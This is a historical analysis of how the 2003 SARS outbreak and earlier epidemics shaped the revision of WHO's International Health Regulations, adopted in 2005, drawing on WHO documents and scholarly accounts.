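# Why the SARS outbreak broke the deadlock over international health law reform

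## The old health regulations, the stalled revision and the 2003 outbreak

The International Health Regulations legally require the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) to warn one another of dangerous outbreaks and to limit the restrictions they place on each other's trade and travellers. For half a century the regulations covered only a handful of diseases, and governments often ignored their obligations. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked for a new text, but the revision repeatedly missed its target dates. In early 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown pneumonia, spread from southern China to some thirty countries and territories. The Assembly adopted far more demanding regulations on 23 May 2005.

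This order of events suggests that the outbreak broke the deadlock, but it does not show how. Within a few months, SARS cost money, embarrassed a government and raised WHO's standing. In the same years, governments also feared biological terrorism and a new influenza. Telling these possible causes apart requires knowing something about the old rules and why they failed.

### The 1969 Regulations

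The regulations in force when SARS appeared dated from 1969, but their substance was much older. When cholera swept Europe in the 1830s and 1840s, each country imposed its own quarantine rules, which delayed ships and cost merchants money. European states met in Paris in 1851 to seek common rules, and the treaties of the following century were all meant to keep disease out while keeping trade moving. In 1951 the World Health Assembly replaced twelve of these agreements with a single code, which it renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. In *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, the law professor Fidler (2005) finds that the rules changed little in substance between the treaties of the 1890s and the 1969 Regulations.

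Under the 1969 Regulations, a government had to notify WHO of any outbreak of a listed disease on its territory. It also had to maintain basic health services at its ports and airports, including the removal of rats from ships and insects from aircraft. When another country reported an outbreak, the government could apply only the measures the Regulations allowed to that country's goods and travellers, such as requiring a yellow fever vaccination certificate. WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper that explained the planned revision to governments, justifies this limit on the grounds that without a fixed template other countries tend to overreact, and the affected country loses more trade and tourism than public health requires. The Regulations therefore amounted to a bargain in which a government reported information that could hurt it and in return had a legal claim to restrained treatment.

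By 1981 the list held only cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases that delegates had discussed in Paris in 1851. Fidler traces the choice to the interests of the states that drafted the early treaties. The European and North American powers wanted protection from diseases that came from elsewhere, above all Asia and the Middle East, with little disruption to their own trade. The main treaty left out illnesses long common in Europe until 1926, when typhus and smallpox were added. The 1951 code named six diseases. No others were added after that, and smallpox was the last to be removed, in 1981, after its eradication.

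Nobody had much reason to lengthen the list of diseases again. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics had made infectious disease a smaller worry in rich countries, while WHO and the poorer countries focused on eradication campaigns and primary health care. When AIDS appeared, officials considered adding it but decided against it, partly because a longer list looked pointless when governments were already neglecting their duties on the diseases it covered. Officials turned to human rights law instead.

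That neglect is easy to understand in the case of a health ministry that had just found cholera in a port city. If it notified WHO, the case automatically appeared in WHO's weekly bulletin, because the 1969 Regulations did not allow for confidential reports. Other governments were then supposed to impose no more restrictions than the Regulations allowed, but they often exceeded that limit, and nobody enforced it. If the ministry kept quiet, it faced no penalty, and the country kept its trade for as long as the outbreak stayed secret. India's experience with plague in 1994 showed other governments how much an outbreak could cost. WHO put the country's losses at about 1.7 billion US dollars, and other countries spent millions more on needless countermeasures.

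WHO's *Revision and updating of the International Health Regulations* (1999) also attributes some failures to report outbreaks to a lack of resources, since some health systems could not identify an outbreak or deal with it. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a report by the secretariat (WHO's staff under its Director-General), describes a growing tendency to report early in exchange for help. During the largest Ebola outbreak then on record, the affected country notified WHO as soon as it suspected the first cases, and its borders stayed open throughout. Although the secretariat was praising its own services here, it still counted the fear of lost trade and tourism among the major obstacles to making the Regulations work.

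WHO could do little when a government did not report an outbreak, because the 1969 Regulations let it act only on information from the affected state. It could not act on a newspaper report or a doctor's e-mail, however reliable. Fidler knows of only one case in which WHO published information on a listed disease that the affected state had not supplied. In that case, in 1970, Guinea failed to report a cholera outbreak, and the Director-General told other governments about it, though he admitted that the Regulations did not support him. From the late 1990s the secretariat gathered reports from the press and the internet, but this practice had no basis in the Regulations.

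### How WHO makes binding rules

Most treaties bind only the states that agree to them, and the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), in force since 7 April 1948, applies the same principle to conventions. Under Article 19, the Assembly adopts a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention takes effect for each member only when that member accepts it through its own constitutional procedures. Article 20 gives members eighteen months to act, and a member that has not accepted by then must state its reasons.

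Health regulations, unlike conventions, bind governments that take no action. Article 21 lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and other ways of preventing the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, these come into force for every member after due notice, except for members that notify the Director-General of a rejection or a reservation (an exception for themselves on some point) before the deadline in the notice.

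This opt-out procedure makes agreement easier. WHO does not have to wait for each state to ratify, and a government that wants to stay out must say so by a deadline, which draws attention to it. The procedure also avoids the patchwork that the US State Department complained of in 1947, when some important shipping and aviation nations were parties to outdated treaties and others to no treaty at all. The closing articles of the 1969 Regulations, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), also limited reservations. The Assembly could object to a reservation, and if the state did not then withdraw it, the Regulations did not take effect for that state.

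The opt-out procedure cannot explain why agreement came in 2005, because it was already in place when the Assembly adopted its first code in 1951 and stayed the same while the list of diseases shrank and through the slow years after 1995. Fidler remarks that WHO's power to make quick updates to its rules turned out to be more innovative in theory than in practice. He quotes WHO's legal counsel, who in 1989 called it unrealistic to fight disease with binding regulations because the Assembly could not adopt them fast enough. The opt-out may even have slowed the drafting, since a government that will be bound by default has good reason to raise its objections before the vote. The procedure can explain why binding law followed quickly once governments were willing to agree, but not why they became willing.

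### The 1995 request and the outbreak

On 12 May 1995, in resolution WHA48.7, the Assembly asked the Director-General to prepare a revision of the 1969 Regulations and urged broad participation in the work. The secretariat later explained that the Assembly acted because new diseases were emerging, old ones were coming back and commercial air travel was helping to spread both. The Assembly also called stronger surveillance and disease control within each country the main defence against international spread. The secretariat and the experts it consulted were responsible for the drafting. The first group of experts met that December and reviewed the outbreaks of cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. They kept the old aim of maximum protection with minimum interference in traffic, and recommended that states report a wider range of outbreaks and that WHO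 also use sources other than governments. More than seven years later, after several missed deadlines, the 1969 Regulations were still in force.

SARS began in November 2002 in Guangdong, the Chinese province that borders Hong Kong. China concealed the extent of the outbreak in its first months. On 11 February 2003 it notified WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and people who caught the virus there carried it to Hanoi, Toronto and Singapore. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and declared the disease contained on 5 July 2003, although a few more cases followed until May 2004. The count to the end of July 2003 was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Mainland China had 5,327 cases and 349 deaths, Hong Kong 1,755 and 299, Taiwan 346 and 73, Canada 251 and 43, and Singapore 238 and 33. Nowhere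 else had more than 63 cases.

Governments had no duty under the 1969 Regulations to report SARS cases, because in 2003 the Regulations applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever.

### The 2005 Regulations

The text that the Assembly adopted in May 2005, and which took effect in June 2007, rests on a new category, the public health emergency of international concern. The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated international response. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, go through the reporting system article by article. The main differences from the older text are these:

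| | 1969 Regulations | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Events a state must report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Any event that may be an emergency of international concern, whatever its cause |
| Information WHO may use | Notifications from the affected government | Also reports from other governments, organisations and unofficial sources |
| Who declares an emergency | No such category | The Director-General |
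| Measures against an affected country | A fixed maximum in the text | WHO recommendations for the event; a state that restricts trade or travel further must inform WHO within 48 hours |
| Capacity a state must maintain | Health services at ports and airports | Also surveillance and response at local, intermediate and national level |

Local health workers report an unusual event to the national authorities, who have 48 hours to assess it. They use a decision chart in an annex to the Regulations, which covers, among other things, how serious the event is and how likely it is to spread abroad. If the event may amount to an emergency of international concern, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, polio, influenza of a new subtype or SARS is enough to require notification. If WHO hears of an event from someone else first, it can ask the government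 to verify it, and the government must respond within 24 hours. The Director-General then decides whether the event is an emergency, and the affected state cannot veto the decision.

"Disease" here covers any illness or condition that could threaten human health, so an accidental chemical release or a deliberate attack falls under the same duty as a natural epidemic. The drafters accepted that this would include many events that prove harmless to other countries. Baker and Fidler describe a trial in which British investigators applied a 2004 draft of the decision chart to thirty events reported in the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales the previous year. Twelve would have required a report to WHO, including every event the investigators considered a potential international emergency. Britain had good surveillance, but many other countries had little, so the 2005 Regulations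 gave governments until June 2012 to build the necessary capacity, with extensions to 2016 at the latest.

Fear of losing trade and tourism still gives governments a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, and Baker and Fidler count it among the obstacles to the new system. But a government can no longer keep WHO from acting simply by withholding a notification. States made this large concession after years of failing to finish a new text.

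### Five proposed causes

Fidler calls SARS the "tipping point" of the revision. On the day the new rules were adopted, however, WHO said they reflected thirty years of lessons, especially the experience of SARS and avian influenza, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005). The proposed explanations can be reduced to five.

One explanation is economic: SARS cost Asian economies and Canada so much in lost travel and trade that governments came to see another country's silence as a threat to their own income. China's loss of reputation may also have taught governments that hiding an outbreak could harm them more than reporting it. WHO's leadership may have mattered too, because the secretariat issued alerts and travel advisories (public advice to postpone travel to a named place) without clear legal authority, and could afterwards point out that the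 outbreak had ended. Fear of bioterrorism, which grew after the anthrax attacks in the United States in October 2001, may have led powerful states to treat disease surveillance as a security matter even before SARS emerged. Fear of avian influenza may have kept up the pressure for reform after SARS ended, since experts warned during the negotiations that the avian influenza outbreaks in Asia could grow into a pandemic.

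## What SARS changed and what was already under way

WHO had a target date for the new Regulations, a plan for negotiations open to all member states and an outline of the text before anyone at its headquarters knew how serious SARS was. The outbreak can therefore explain only what governments did beyond these preparations.

### Six target dates

In 1996 WHO hoped to submit a revised text to the Assembly in 1998. Fidler traces later changes to this date through WHO's progress reports. In January 1998 the secretariat moved it to 1999, and that July to 1999 or 2000. In July 2000, after missing that deadline, it chose 2003. In February 2001 it promised a text by May 2004 at the latest, and in May 2002 it was still planning for 2004. In a report dated 15 December 2002, the secretariat told the Executive Board, the smaller body that prepares resolutions for the Assembly, that it expected the new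 Regulations to be ready in 2005.

The virus had been spreading in Guangdong for about a month by then, but international surveillance networks did not pick up the first reports of an unusual pneumonia until January 2003, according to *Disease Diplomacy*, a history of the revision by Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton (2015). SARS therefore did not set the May 2005 target date or bring it forward. The question is why governments met this target, the sixth, after WHO had given up the first five.

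They met it even though the work had fallen behind again. The December plan called for a complete technical draft by the end of 2002, regional meetings to build consensus in 2003, and then a working group of member states. By 24 March 2003, WHO's secretariat had postponed the technical draft until some time before May. Governments received the first full legal text in January 2004 and discussed it in their regions that year, about a year later than planned. The WHO department responsible for the revision also had to deal with SARS, so the outbreak may have caused part of this delay.

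The revision was already behind the December 2002 plan when a draft appeared in January 2004, though Fidler treats that draft as evidence that SARS had sped up the process. The process sped up over the next sixteen months, when governments fitted the regional talks and three negotiating sessions into the time that was left. More than 500 delegates from over 150 states came to the first session in November 2004. They could not agree on a text then or in February 2005, but they finished on 14 May, nine days before the Assembly adopted the result.

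### The failed trial of syndrome reporting

A competing explanation for the long delay before SARS is technical. The experts who met in December 1995 wanted governments to report certain syndromes (groups of symptoms) instead of listed diseases, so that the rules would also cover diseases not yet identified. The draft that WHO circulated in early 1998 named acute haemorrhagic fever, acute respiratory syndrome, acute diarrhoea, acute jaundice and acute neurological syndrome, and allowed for others. That draft would probably have covered an outbreak like SARS.

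The 1998 draft also already allowed WHO to use reports from sources other than governments. It set up a Committee of Arbitration, which could give a binding ruling when one state accused another of excessive restrictions on its trade or travellers. Fidler (2004) notes in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* that the draft did not win wide approval among member states.

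In October 1997 WHO began testing syndrome reporting in 21 countries (the secretariat later gave the number as 22). Some were not ready to start on time, and by January 1999 WHO had received so little information that its advisers recommended extending the trial to March, when WHO ended it. WHO reviewed the results and concluded that syndromes were difficult to report in the field and that it could not link them to fixed rules for controlling the spread of disease.

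Under the old bargain, countries reported outbreaks and other countries limited their restrictions in return. This could not work without fixed rules, because the maximum restrictions depended on the disease. A government that hears of "acute diarrhoea" abroad cannot tell which restrictions are reasonable until it knows whether the cause is cholera.

WHO indicated in January 2000 that it would prefer governments to report every health event of international importance, and in February 2001 it announced that syndromes were unsuitable for the Regulations. In May 2001 it engaged the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control to develop criteria for deciding which events were important enough to report. Experts sorted a long list of candidates at a meeting in January 2002, and WHO had a first version of the decision chart by the end of March. Member states were still testing it that December.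 Earlier in 2002, WHO had acknowledged in *Global Crises* that no revised draft of the Regulations yet existed.

The wider scope also created legal work. Rules that covered almost any health risk would overlap with the World Trade Organization's agreement on health-related trade restrictions, and WHO described its negotiations with trade bodies as complex and slow at times. Without the list of diseases, WHO also had to replace the fixed maximum measures, and it settled on writing recommendations for each emergency.

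Even willing governments could hardly have adopted new Regulations in 1999 or 2000, because WHO had no workable text to offer. The technical account explains less of the delay after 2001, when the main idea was in place and mostly drafting and consultation remained. The two accounts also overlap, since countries that start a trial late and send in few reports may lack the means to do better but may also have little interest in the outcome.

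### The resolutions of January and May 2003

On 24 January 2003, nearly seven weeks before WHO's first global alert on SARS, the Executive Board adopted resolution EB111.R13, a draft for the Assembly to pass in May. The Assembly passed an expanded version, resolution WHA56.28, on 28 May. The secretariat had supplied a first draft in December 2002, and comparing the three versions shows what came before the outbreak and what came after.

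| Subject | Secretariat's draft, December 2002 | Executive Board, January 2003 | Assembly, May 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of adoption | None in the resolution | 2005 | 2005 |
| Working group open to all member states | To draw up a draft revision | To review and recommend a draft under Article 21 | As in January |
| Terrorism | Absent | A new threat to health | As in January |
| SARS | Absent | Absent | Cited as evidence that the 1969 Regulations are inadequate |
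| Animals | Absent | Absent | States and WHO to work with veterinary and farming experts |
| National contacts | Absent | Absent | States to appoint officials who can be reached at all times |
| WHO's work during outbreaks | Absent | Absent | The Director-General to use unofficial reports, issue alerts and, when necessary, send teams |

The January text of WHO's Executive Board already contained the decisions that moved the revision from experts to governments. The Board had also made the secretariat's draft firmer by adding the year 2005 and a reference to Article 21, which tied the working group to the procedure for binding regulations. It also added the clause on terrorism. The Board had only 32 members, so its vote reveals little about the other governments, and a date on paper required nothing of them. Still, the Board's changes are evidence against the view that states took no interest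 in the revision before SARS.

In March, the secretariat still expected the Assembly to consider the January text. Its report of 24 March 2003, twelve days after the first alert, did not mention SARS. The Assembly met on 19 May, during the outbreak. At a regional meeting that June, delegates from the Americas recalled a long debate on SARS at the Assembly and complained that information had flowed poorly early in the crisis, according to the *Final Report* (2003) of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional arm.

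The clauses that WHO's member states added in May applied before the new Regulations were ready. In them, the member states asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account after checking them, and to warn other countries of a serious threat. WHO had to inform the affected government before issuing a warning, and had to follow criteria developed jointly with member states.

Most of these additions had precedents. In *Global Crises*, WHO had proposed national contacts available around the clock and the use of unofficial information. Fidler notes that the Assembly had already approved using non-governmental information in May 2001. SARS led governments to put parts of the planned reform into practice two years early, but the working group and the date were already in the text that the Board had recommended before the alert.

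### The 2002 proposals and the 2005 text

WHO set out ten core proposals in *Global Crises* several months before the first known case of SARS. These included most of the main features of the 2005 Regulations.

| Subject | WHO's proposals, 2002 | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Public health emergencies of international concern, identified with a decision chart | The same category and a similar chart, with lists of named diseases added |
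| Speed of reporting | Prompt | Within 24 hours of a national assessment |
| Unofficial reports | WHO may use them, and states must reply to its questions | The same, with a 24-hour limit for the reply |
| National capacity | Minimum requirements, perhaps with a period of grace | Minimum requirements, with five years to meet them and possible extensions |
| Judging an event | WHO assesses it together with the affected state | The Director-General decides, after hearing a committee of experts |
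| Restrictions by other states | States must apply the measures WHO recommends | States may go further if they can justify it scientifically |

The chart in the 2002 paper already used the four criteria in the later drafts: how serious an event is, how unexpected it is, how likely it is to spread abroad, and how likely it is to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The extension beyond infectious disease began even earlier, when WHO first raised chemical and nuclear risks in a progress report of February 2001. The Assembly endorsed that approach in May 2002.

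Some of the later changes can be linked to SARS. In 2002, WHO had proposed to assess risk together with the affected state, but under the January 2004 draft it could decide alone whether an event was an emergency. China's conduct in early 2003 had shown how badly joint assessment could go without the state's cooperation, though no drafting record ties the change to that episode. SARS is also named as one of four diseases for which even a single case requires notification.

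The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO emerged from the 2004 consultations. The January draft gave states 24 hours to assess an event and required them to notify WHO "immediately" afterwards. During the regional meetings, governments proposed a fixed limit for notification as well. Several doubted they could meet it, but Davies and colleagues find no suggestion in the records that states should give up timely reporting.

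Other changes made after SARS reduced WHO's role. In the 2004 consultations, governments complained that WHO had not been open about how it developed its travel advisories during the outbreak. They insisted that the Director-General consult a committee of experts before issuing recommendations, and they refused to give WHO final authority over their border measures. Some feared a conflict with trade law, and others objected that an international organisation should not judge a sovereign state's measures. SARS therefore influenced the text both by strengthening the case for fast reporting and by alerting governments to how much power a Director-General could use.

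In 2002 WHO had only made proposals, and the paper warned that all of them needed extensive consultation. Governments could have rejected them all, just as they had declined to accept the 1998 draft. The main ideas predated SARS, but the outbreak may explain why governments accepted them.

### The tipping-point thesis

Davies and colleagues offer the fullest argument that it does. They start from a theory by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink about how norms, or shared standards of proper conduct, spread among states. At first, a few norm entrepreneurs, the people or bodies promoting a new standard, persuade few states to accept it. Once more than a third of states have accepted it, or a smaller group whose refusal would make it fail, the rest follow quickly because refusing has become worse for them than accepting.

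In this account, the WHO secretariat had campaigned since the 1990s for prompt and open reporting. Most governments agreed in principle but would not commit where their own interests were at stake. SARS made enough of them willing to do so. The main evidence is that, during the outbreak, nearly all affected states reported their cases to WHO without any duty to do so, and other governments condemned China for concealment although it had broken no rule. In the later negotiations, delegates cited SARS more often than any other example, and no government disputed the need for a wider duty to report. Mary Whelan, who chaired the talks, remembered an unusual sense of common purpose.

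David Heymann, who led WHO's work on communicable diseases during the outbreak, gave similar testimony. He blamed the delays on governments that felt no urgency, and said they "really never engaged in earnest until after the SARS outbreak".

The written record gives Heymann's explanation some support. By March 2003 only six governments had sent WHO written comments on the proposals: Australia, Burkina Faso, China, Latvia, Turkey and the United States. In 2004, as Fidler reports, 39 did so. Part of the increase must have come from governments having a complete legal text to comment on for the first time. Some governments had also shown interest earlier. By the spring of 2002, 57 countries had answered WHO's request to name a national contact for the revision, and 35 were working with the secretariat on parts of it. Heymann himself had helped to lead the campaign for reform, and his explanation,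 which rests on governments' indifference, leaves out the secretariat's own failed trial.

Davies and colleagues write that governments agreed to convene the working group in the immediate aftermath of SARS, and they trace the call for adoption in 2005 to the resolution of May 2003. But both provisions were already in the Executive Board's text of January 2003. Their thesis is therefore weak as an explanation of the mandate, though it remains plausible for the negotiations of 2004 and 2005, when governments had to accept specific duties.

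The political scientist Andrew Price-Smith objects that states acted out of material interest, mainly economic, and that no new norm was needed to explain their actions. *Disease Diplomacy* replies that the outbreak and WHO's arguments changed how governments saw their interests. The two explanations are hard to separate in 2005, because a government that feared another costly epidemic and one that had come to see openness as a duty would both have voted for the new rules. They would behave differently only once openness threatened their economies again. How governments acted in later epidemics is therefore better evidence for or against a change of norms than the vote.

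### A ready proposal and a short opportunity

Another political scientist, John Kingdon, developed a model in the 1980s that gives less weight to changes of belief. He studied how issues reach the agenda of the United States government and described three streams that run largely independently of each other. The first is problems that catch officials' attention, often because of a disaster. The second is proposals that specialists develop over years, whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of staff and the general mood. Major change becomes likely during a policy window, a short period when attention to a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Someone usually has to present the existing proposal as the answer to the new problem before attention moves on and the window closes.

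In this model, both the technical work and SARS help explain the revision of the Regulations. Governments recognised the problem in 1995, but WHO had no proposal. Its 1998 proposal did not work. By 2002 it had a workable one, but few governments were paying attention. When SARS drew their attention, the secretariat could offer a scheme it had already worked out. If the same outbreak had come in 1998, governments might have rushed through a system of syndrome reporting that WHO later found unworkable, or lost interest while the experts started again.

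According to the norm theory, the effect of SARS should outlast the crisis, whereas in Kingdon's model the policy window should close within months or a few years unless something keeps it open. Two years passed between the end of SARS and the adoption of the new text, which is long for a window. Either governments had changed their views more lastingly, or another threat renewed their attention, as fear of avian influenza may have done in 2004.

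Kingdon's model is also easy to fit to any reform after the fact, since every successful reform involves a problem, a proposal and political support. It can be tested only when the proposal can be dated independently of the crisis, as it can here because WHO published its scheme in 2002.

### Three outcomes and how to test the causes

"The SARS reform" covers three outcomes, and a cause may explain one without explaining the others. In May 2003 the Assembly set up the working group and aimed for adoption in 2005. WHO and governments settled the content of the new rules over several years, mostly before SARS. In May 2005 governments adopted the rules on schedule. SARS had little influence on the core of the mandate and only a partial influence on the content. The case for its influence is strongest for the adoption, when governments finally had to accept binding duties by a fixed date.

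The simplest way to test the proposed causes is to check their dates. A threat that governments first noticed in 2004 cannot explain a resolution of May 2003, though concerns they already had in 2001 may explain parts of the January draft. An early date does not prove influence, and some causes may have mattered only after the negotiations had started.

If a cause moved governments, it should also appear in resolutions, drafts and records of debate. The clause on terrorism and the May resolution's reference to SARS are two examples. These records are imperfect evidence of motive, because diplomats cite whatever reasons their colleagues will accept. A government worried about its tourist trade could talk about global health instead, and one embarrassed by its own conduct had good reason not to mention it.

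Comparing SARS with other outbreaks can help test whether economic losses were enough to produce new rules. If they were, earlier epidemics that caused large losses should have led to new rules too. If those epidemics did not, SARS must have differed in some way that mattered, such as which countries lost money or how quickly the disease reached them. Outbreaks after 2005 also allow this comparison, although governments by then had different rules and had experienced SARS.

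If SARS had never left Guangdong, the Assembly would very probably still have passed the January resolution, since it had a text from the Executive Board and there was no sign of organised opposition. A working group would then have met to discuss a draft based on the 2002 proposals. Those proposals already included the use of unofficial reports, which Fidler lists among the parts of the revision that did not delay it.

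Adoption of the revised Regulations in 2005 would have been much less certain without the outbreak. WHO had already given up five targets, and even with SARS fresh in their memory, delegates needed three negotiating sessions. They disagreed on issues including what states should hand over to WHO after a suspected deliberate release and whether the Regulations would apply directly to Taiwan. With less pressure to finish, they could easily have carried those disputes into 2006 or beyond.

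Without SARS, countries would therefore most likely have adopted similar Regulations, but later. How much later is hard to judge. The earlier postponements were partly due to the failed syndrome trial, and WHO had found an alternative by 2002, so the missed dates may suggest a longer delay than would have occurred. Fear of avian influenza in 2004 could also have created some of the urgency that SARS did.

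## Why earlier outbreaks had not been enough

Other epidemics had exposed the faults of the 1969 Regulations before SARS did. Cholera broke out in Peru in 1991, plague in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, Ebola in the Zairean city of Kikwit in 1995, H5N1 avian influenza in Hong Kong in 1997 and the previously unknown Nipah virus in Malaysia in 1998. HIV/AIDS had been spreading around the world since before doctors first described it in 1981. Some of these epidemics helped start the revision, but none produced new binding rules. If SARS did, it must have differed from them in some way or come at a better time.

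### Cholera in Peru

On 29 January 1991, Peru's health ministry heard of an unusual number of stomach illnesses in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. By 9 February, hospitals had admitted 1,859 patients, and 66 people had died. The disease spread to Ecuador, Colombia, Chile, Brazil and much of the rest of Latin America. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) gives a total of 1,041,422 cases and 9,642 deaths by September 1994.

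The 1969 Regulations covered cholera, so Peru's trading partners were supposed to limit their restrictions. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned Peru's perishable foods. Argentina banned its fish and even suspended a football match. Within two weeks the European Community had boycotted Peruvian fish, and according to Cash and Narasimhan it then banned all imports from the country. The United States required cholera tests on all Peruvian food. In April 1991, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by imported food.

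Peru lost an estimated 770 million US dollars in trade that year, and its tourist industry lost another 150 million. It sought compensation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. This was a sensible choice, since WHO could not make other countries obey its rules, but it sent the grievance to trade officials. The World Health Assembly did not ask for new health regulations for another four years.

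### Plague in Surat

On 20 September 1994, a hospital in Surat, an industrial city of more than two million people in western India, admitted seven patients with symptoms of pneumonia. Two died within a day despite treatment with penicillin. Sputum samples contained rod-shaped bacteria that looked like plague, but a laboratory needed another week to confirm it. Officials announced plague without waiting for the result.

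*Troops battle to contain India's outbreak of plague* (Nandan, 1994) reported that the outbreak was India's first epidemic of human plague in 28 years. Between 300,000 and 500,000 people fled the city. To avoid missing cases, health officials counted patients with a wide range of symptoms, and suspected cases rose above 2,700. India formally notified WHO, examined departing travellers who had symptoms and fumigated cargo against rats. On 3 October it declared the epidemic under control.

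Other governments had also acted before laboratory results were available. Bangladesh stopped people and goods at the Indian border before anyone had confirmed a case. Within a week of the first reports, countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean had halted flights to and from India. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food, Italy closed its ports to all Indian goods, and Sweden cancelled textile shipments. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States issued travel warnings. Some countries quarantined Indian travellers or sent them home.

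Most of these measures went well beyond what the 1969 Regulations allowed. A ship or aircraft counted as infected with plague only if there was a human case on board, if rats on board were dying in unusual numbers, or if someone on board had come from an infected area without going through quarantine. Otherwise the receiving country had to treat it as healthy, even if it had come directly from an infected area. WHO asked governments not to restrict trade or travel at all. Governments could take precautions without closing their borders. In the United States, CDC judged the risk to travellers in India to be low, and officials gave passengers arriving from India written information about the symptoms.

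Investigators later found that the outbreak had been small. A WHO team of American and Russian specialists spent ten days in India and found no sign that the disease had spread from Surat to any other major city. The official count was 876 cases and 52 deaths, but one of the Russian members thought that as few as 15 or 20 people in Surat might have died of plague, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Plague Epidemic Called ‘Limited Outbreak’* (1994). An Indian public health institute later concluded that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague.

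Cash and Narasimhan report that most sources put India's losses above 2 billion dollars, somewhat more than WHO's figure of 1.7 billion. An exporters' federation predicted losses of over 1.2 billion in foreign sales alone, though it had an interest in a high number. Cash and Narasimhan also write that India lost at least 2.2 million tourists that season, which is hard to believe because it had fewer than two million foreign visitors in the whole of 1994. But even if the true financial loss was half the usual estimate, the bans cost India far more than treating the disease can have done.

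India had reported quickly, on incomplete evidence, and had taken the precautions the Regulations required, but this did not protect its trade. The losses continued after the outbreak was under control, because some countries still had restrictions in place when the WHO team presented its findings weeks later. The United States had 14 confirmed cases of plague and two deaths in 1994, and Peru and Vietnam each confirmed more cases than India in 1993 and 1994, but these countries attracted far less attention and nobody restricted their trade. A health minister in another poor country could conclude that it was safer to wait for laboratory results, or to call the illness something else.

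Cash and Narasimhan predicted that governments would become more reluctant to report, though they did not name any that had hidden an outbreak because of Surat. There was also a case for openness. David Dennis of CDC, a member of the WHO team, said that 95 per cent of the people still in Surat were taking antibiotics within three days of the plague's identification, and that more would have died if the authorities had acted more slowly. India could hardly have kept the outbreak secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing in front of television cameras.

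India and Peru had suffered mainly from other countries' overreaction. They needed a better guarantee of restraint, and Cash and Narasimhan suggested an international fund to compensate countries for the losses that followed a report. The governments that had imposed the bans had little reason to agree to either, because they had lost almost nothing. The 2005 Regulations do not provide for such a fund. During SARS, by contrast, another government's silence harmed countries with money and influence, and they wanted a stricter duty to report for their own protection.

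### Ebola in Kikwit and the request of 1995

Ebola killed about 250 of the 315 people known to have caught it in and around Kikwit in 1995. The outbreak did not spread beyond Zaire, and there is no widely accepted estimate of its economic cost. WHO has noted that Ebola outbreaks usually stay within a limited area and then die out.

WHO officials who worked on the revision gave the outbreaks in Surat and Kikwit much of the credit for starting it. David Heymann recalled that the two outbreaks "jammed the switchboards at WHO", which had no good way of getting information out. His colleague Guénaël Rodier, who had been on the WHO team in Surat, said plague had shown that the Regulations were obsolete and Ebola had shown that they needed to cover new infections. A later briefing note, *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, instead attributes the revision to countries' uneven compliance during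 the outbreaks in Peru, India and Zaire. This explanation fits Peru and India better than Zaire, since there were no Ebola rules to comply with.

The Ebola outbreak in Kikwit is a weak explanation for the Assembly's request for revision. Foreign laboratories confirmed the virus only days before the vote on 12 May 1995, when the campaign for better surveillance was already well advanced. In 1992 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, had warned of new infections and called for a global surveillance system. Some of the same experts met at WHO in April 1994, five months before the plague in Surat, and in early 1995 the Executive Board endorsed a plan based on their advice. Davies and colleagues trace this sequence in detail. Surat gave the campaign a vivid example, which a WHO assistant director-general used when he presented the case for revision to the Assembly.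 Ebola probably added some urgency at the end.

Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates formally proposed the revision, with Canada and Saudi Arabia as co-sponsors. Three of the four proposers had stopped importing Indian food a few months earlier. They may have wanted to protect countries that report outbreaks, but they may equally have wanted better warning of disease in India, with which they had close ties. The Assembly adopted the request without objection.

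Asking the secretariat for a new text required very little of governments. Heymann, whom the Director-General put in charge of the work that October, had to find outside money for it and got some from Canada and Britain. Johan Giesecke, who managed the project in 1999 and 2000, remembered "very mild" interest among WHO's senior officials and almost no resources, because a planned treaty on tobacco was taking them all. Technical problems also delayed the work, especially the failed trial of syndrome reporting, but WHO might have solved them sooner with more staff and more pressure from governments. By then, Surat and Kikwit were several years in the past, and neither outbreak had affected the rich countries directly.

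### Two new viruses during the revision

Avian influenza and Nipah both appeared while WHO was writing or testing its first draft, when a frightening outbreak might have speeded up the revision. In Hong Kong in 1997, H5N1 influenza infected 18 people and killed six, the first known human cases of this strain. The authorities traced it to live poultry and at the end of December killed all the chickens in the territory, about 1.5 million birds. The human cases stopped. The poultry trade suffered heavy losses, but no other country reported a case, and the Regulations did not change.

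Nipah virus caused 265 known cases of severe brain inflammation in Malaysia in 1998 and 1999, 105 of them fatal. Eleven slaughterhouse workers in Singapore also caught it from imported Malaysian pigs, and one died. For months, Malaysian officials thought the disease was Japanese encephalitis, which is spread by mosquitoes, so they sprayed insecticide and vaccinated people, to little effect. Researchers identified the new virus in March 1999. Malaysia destroyed about a million pigs, and estimates of its losses run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

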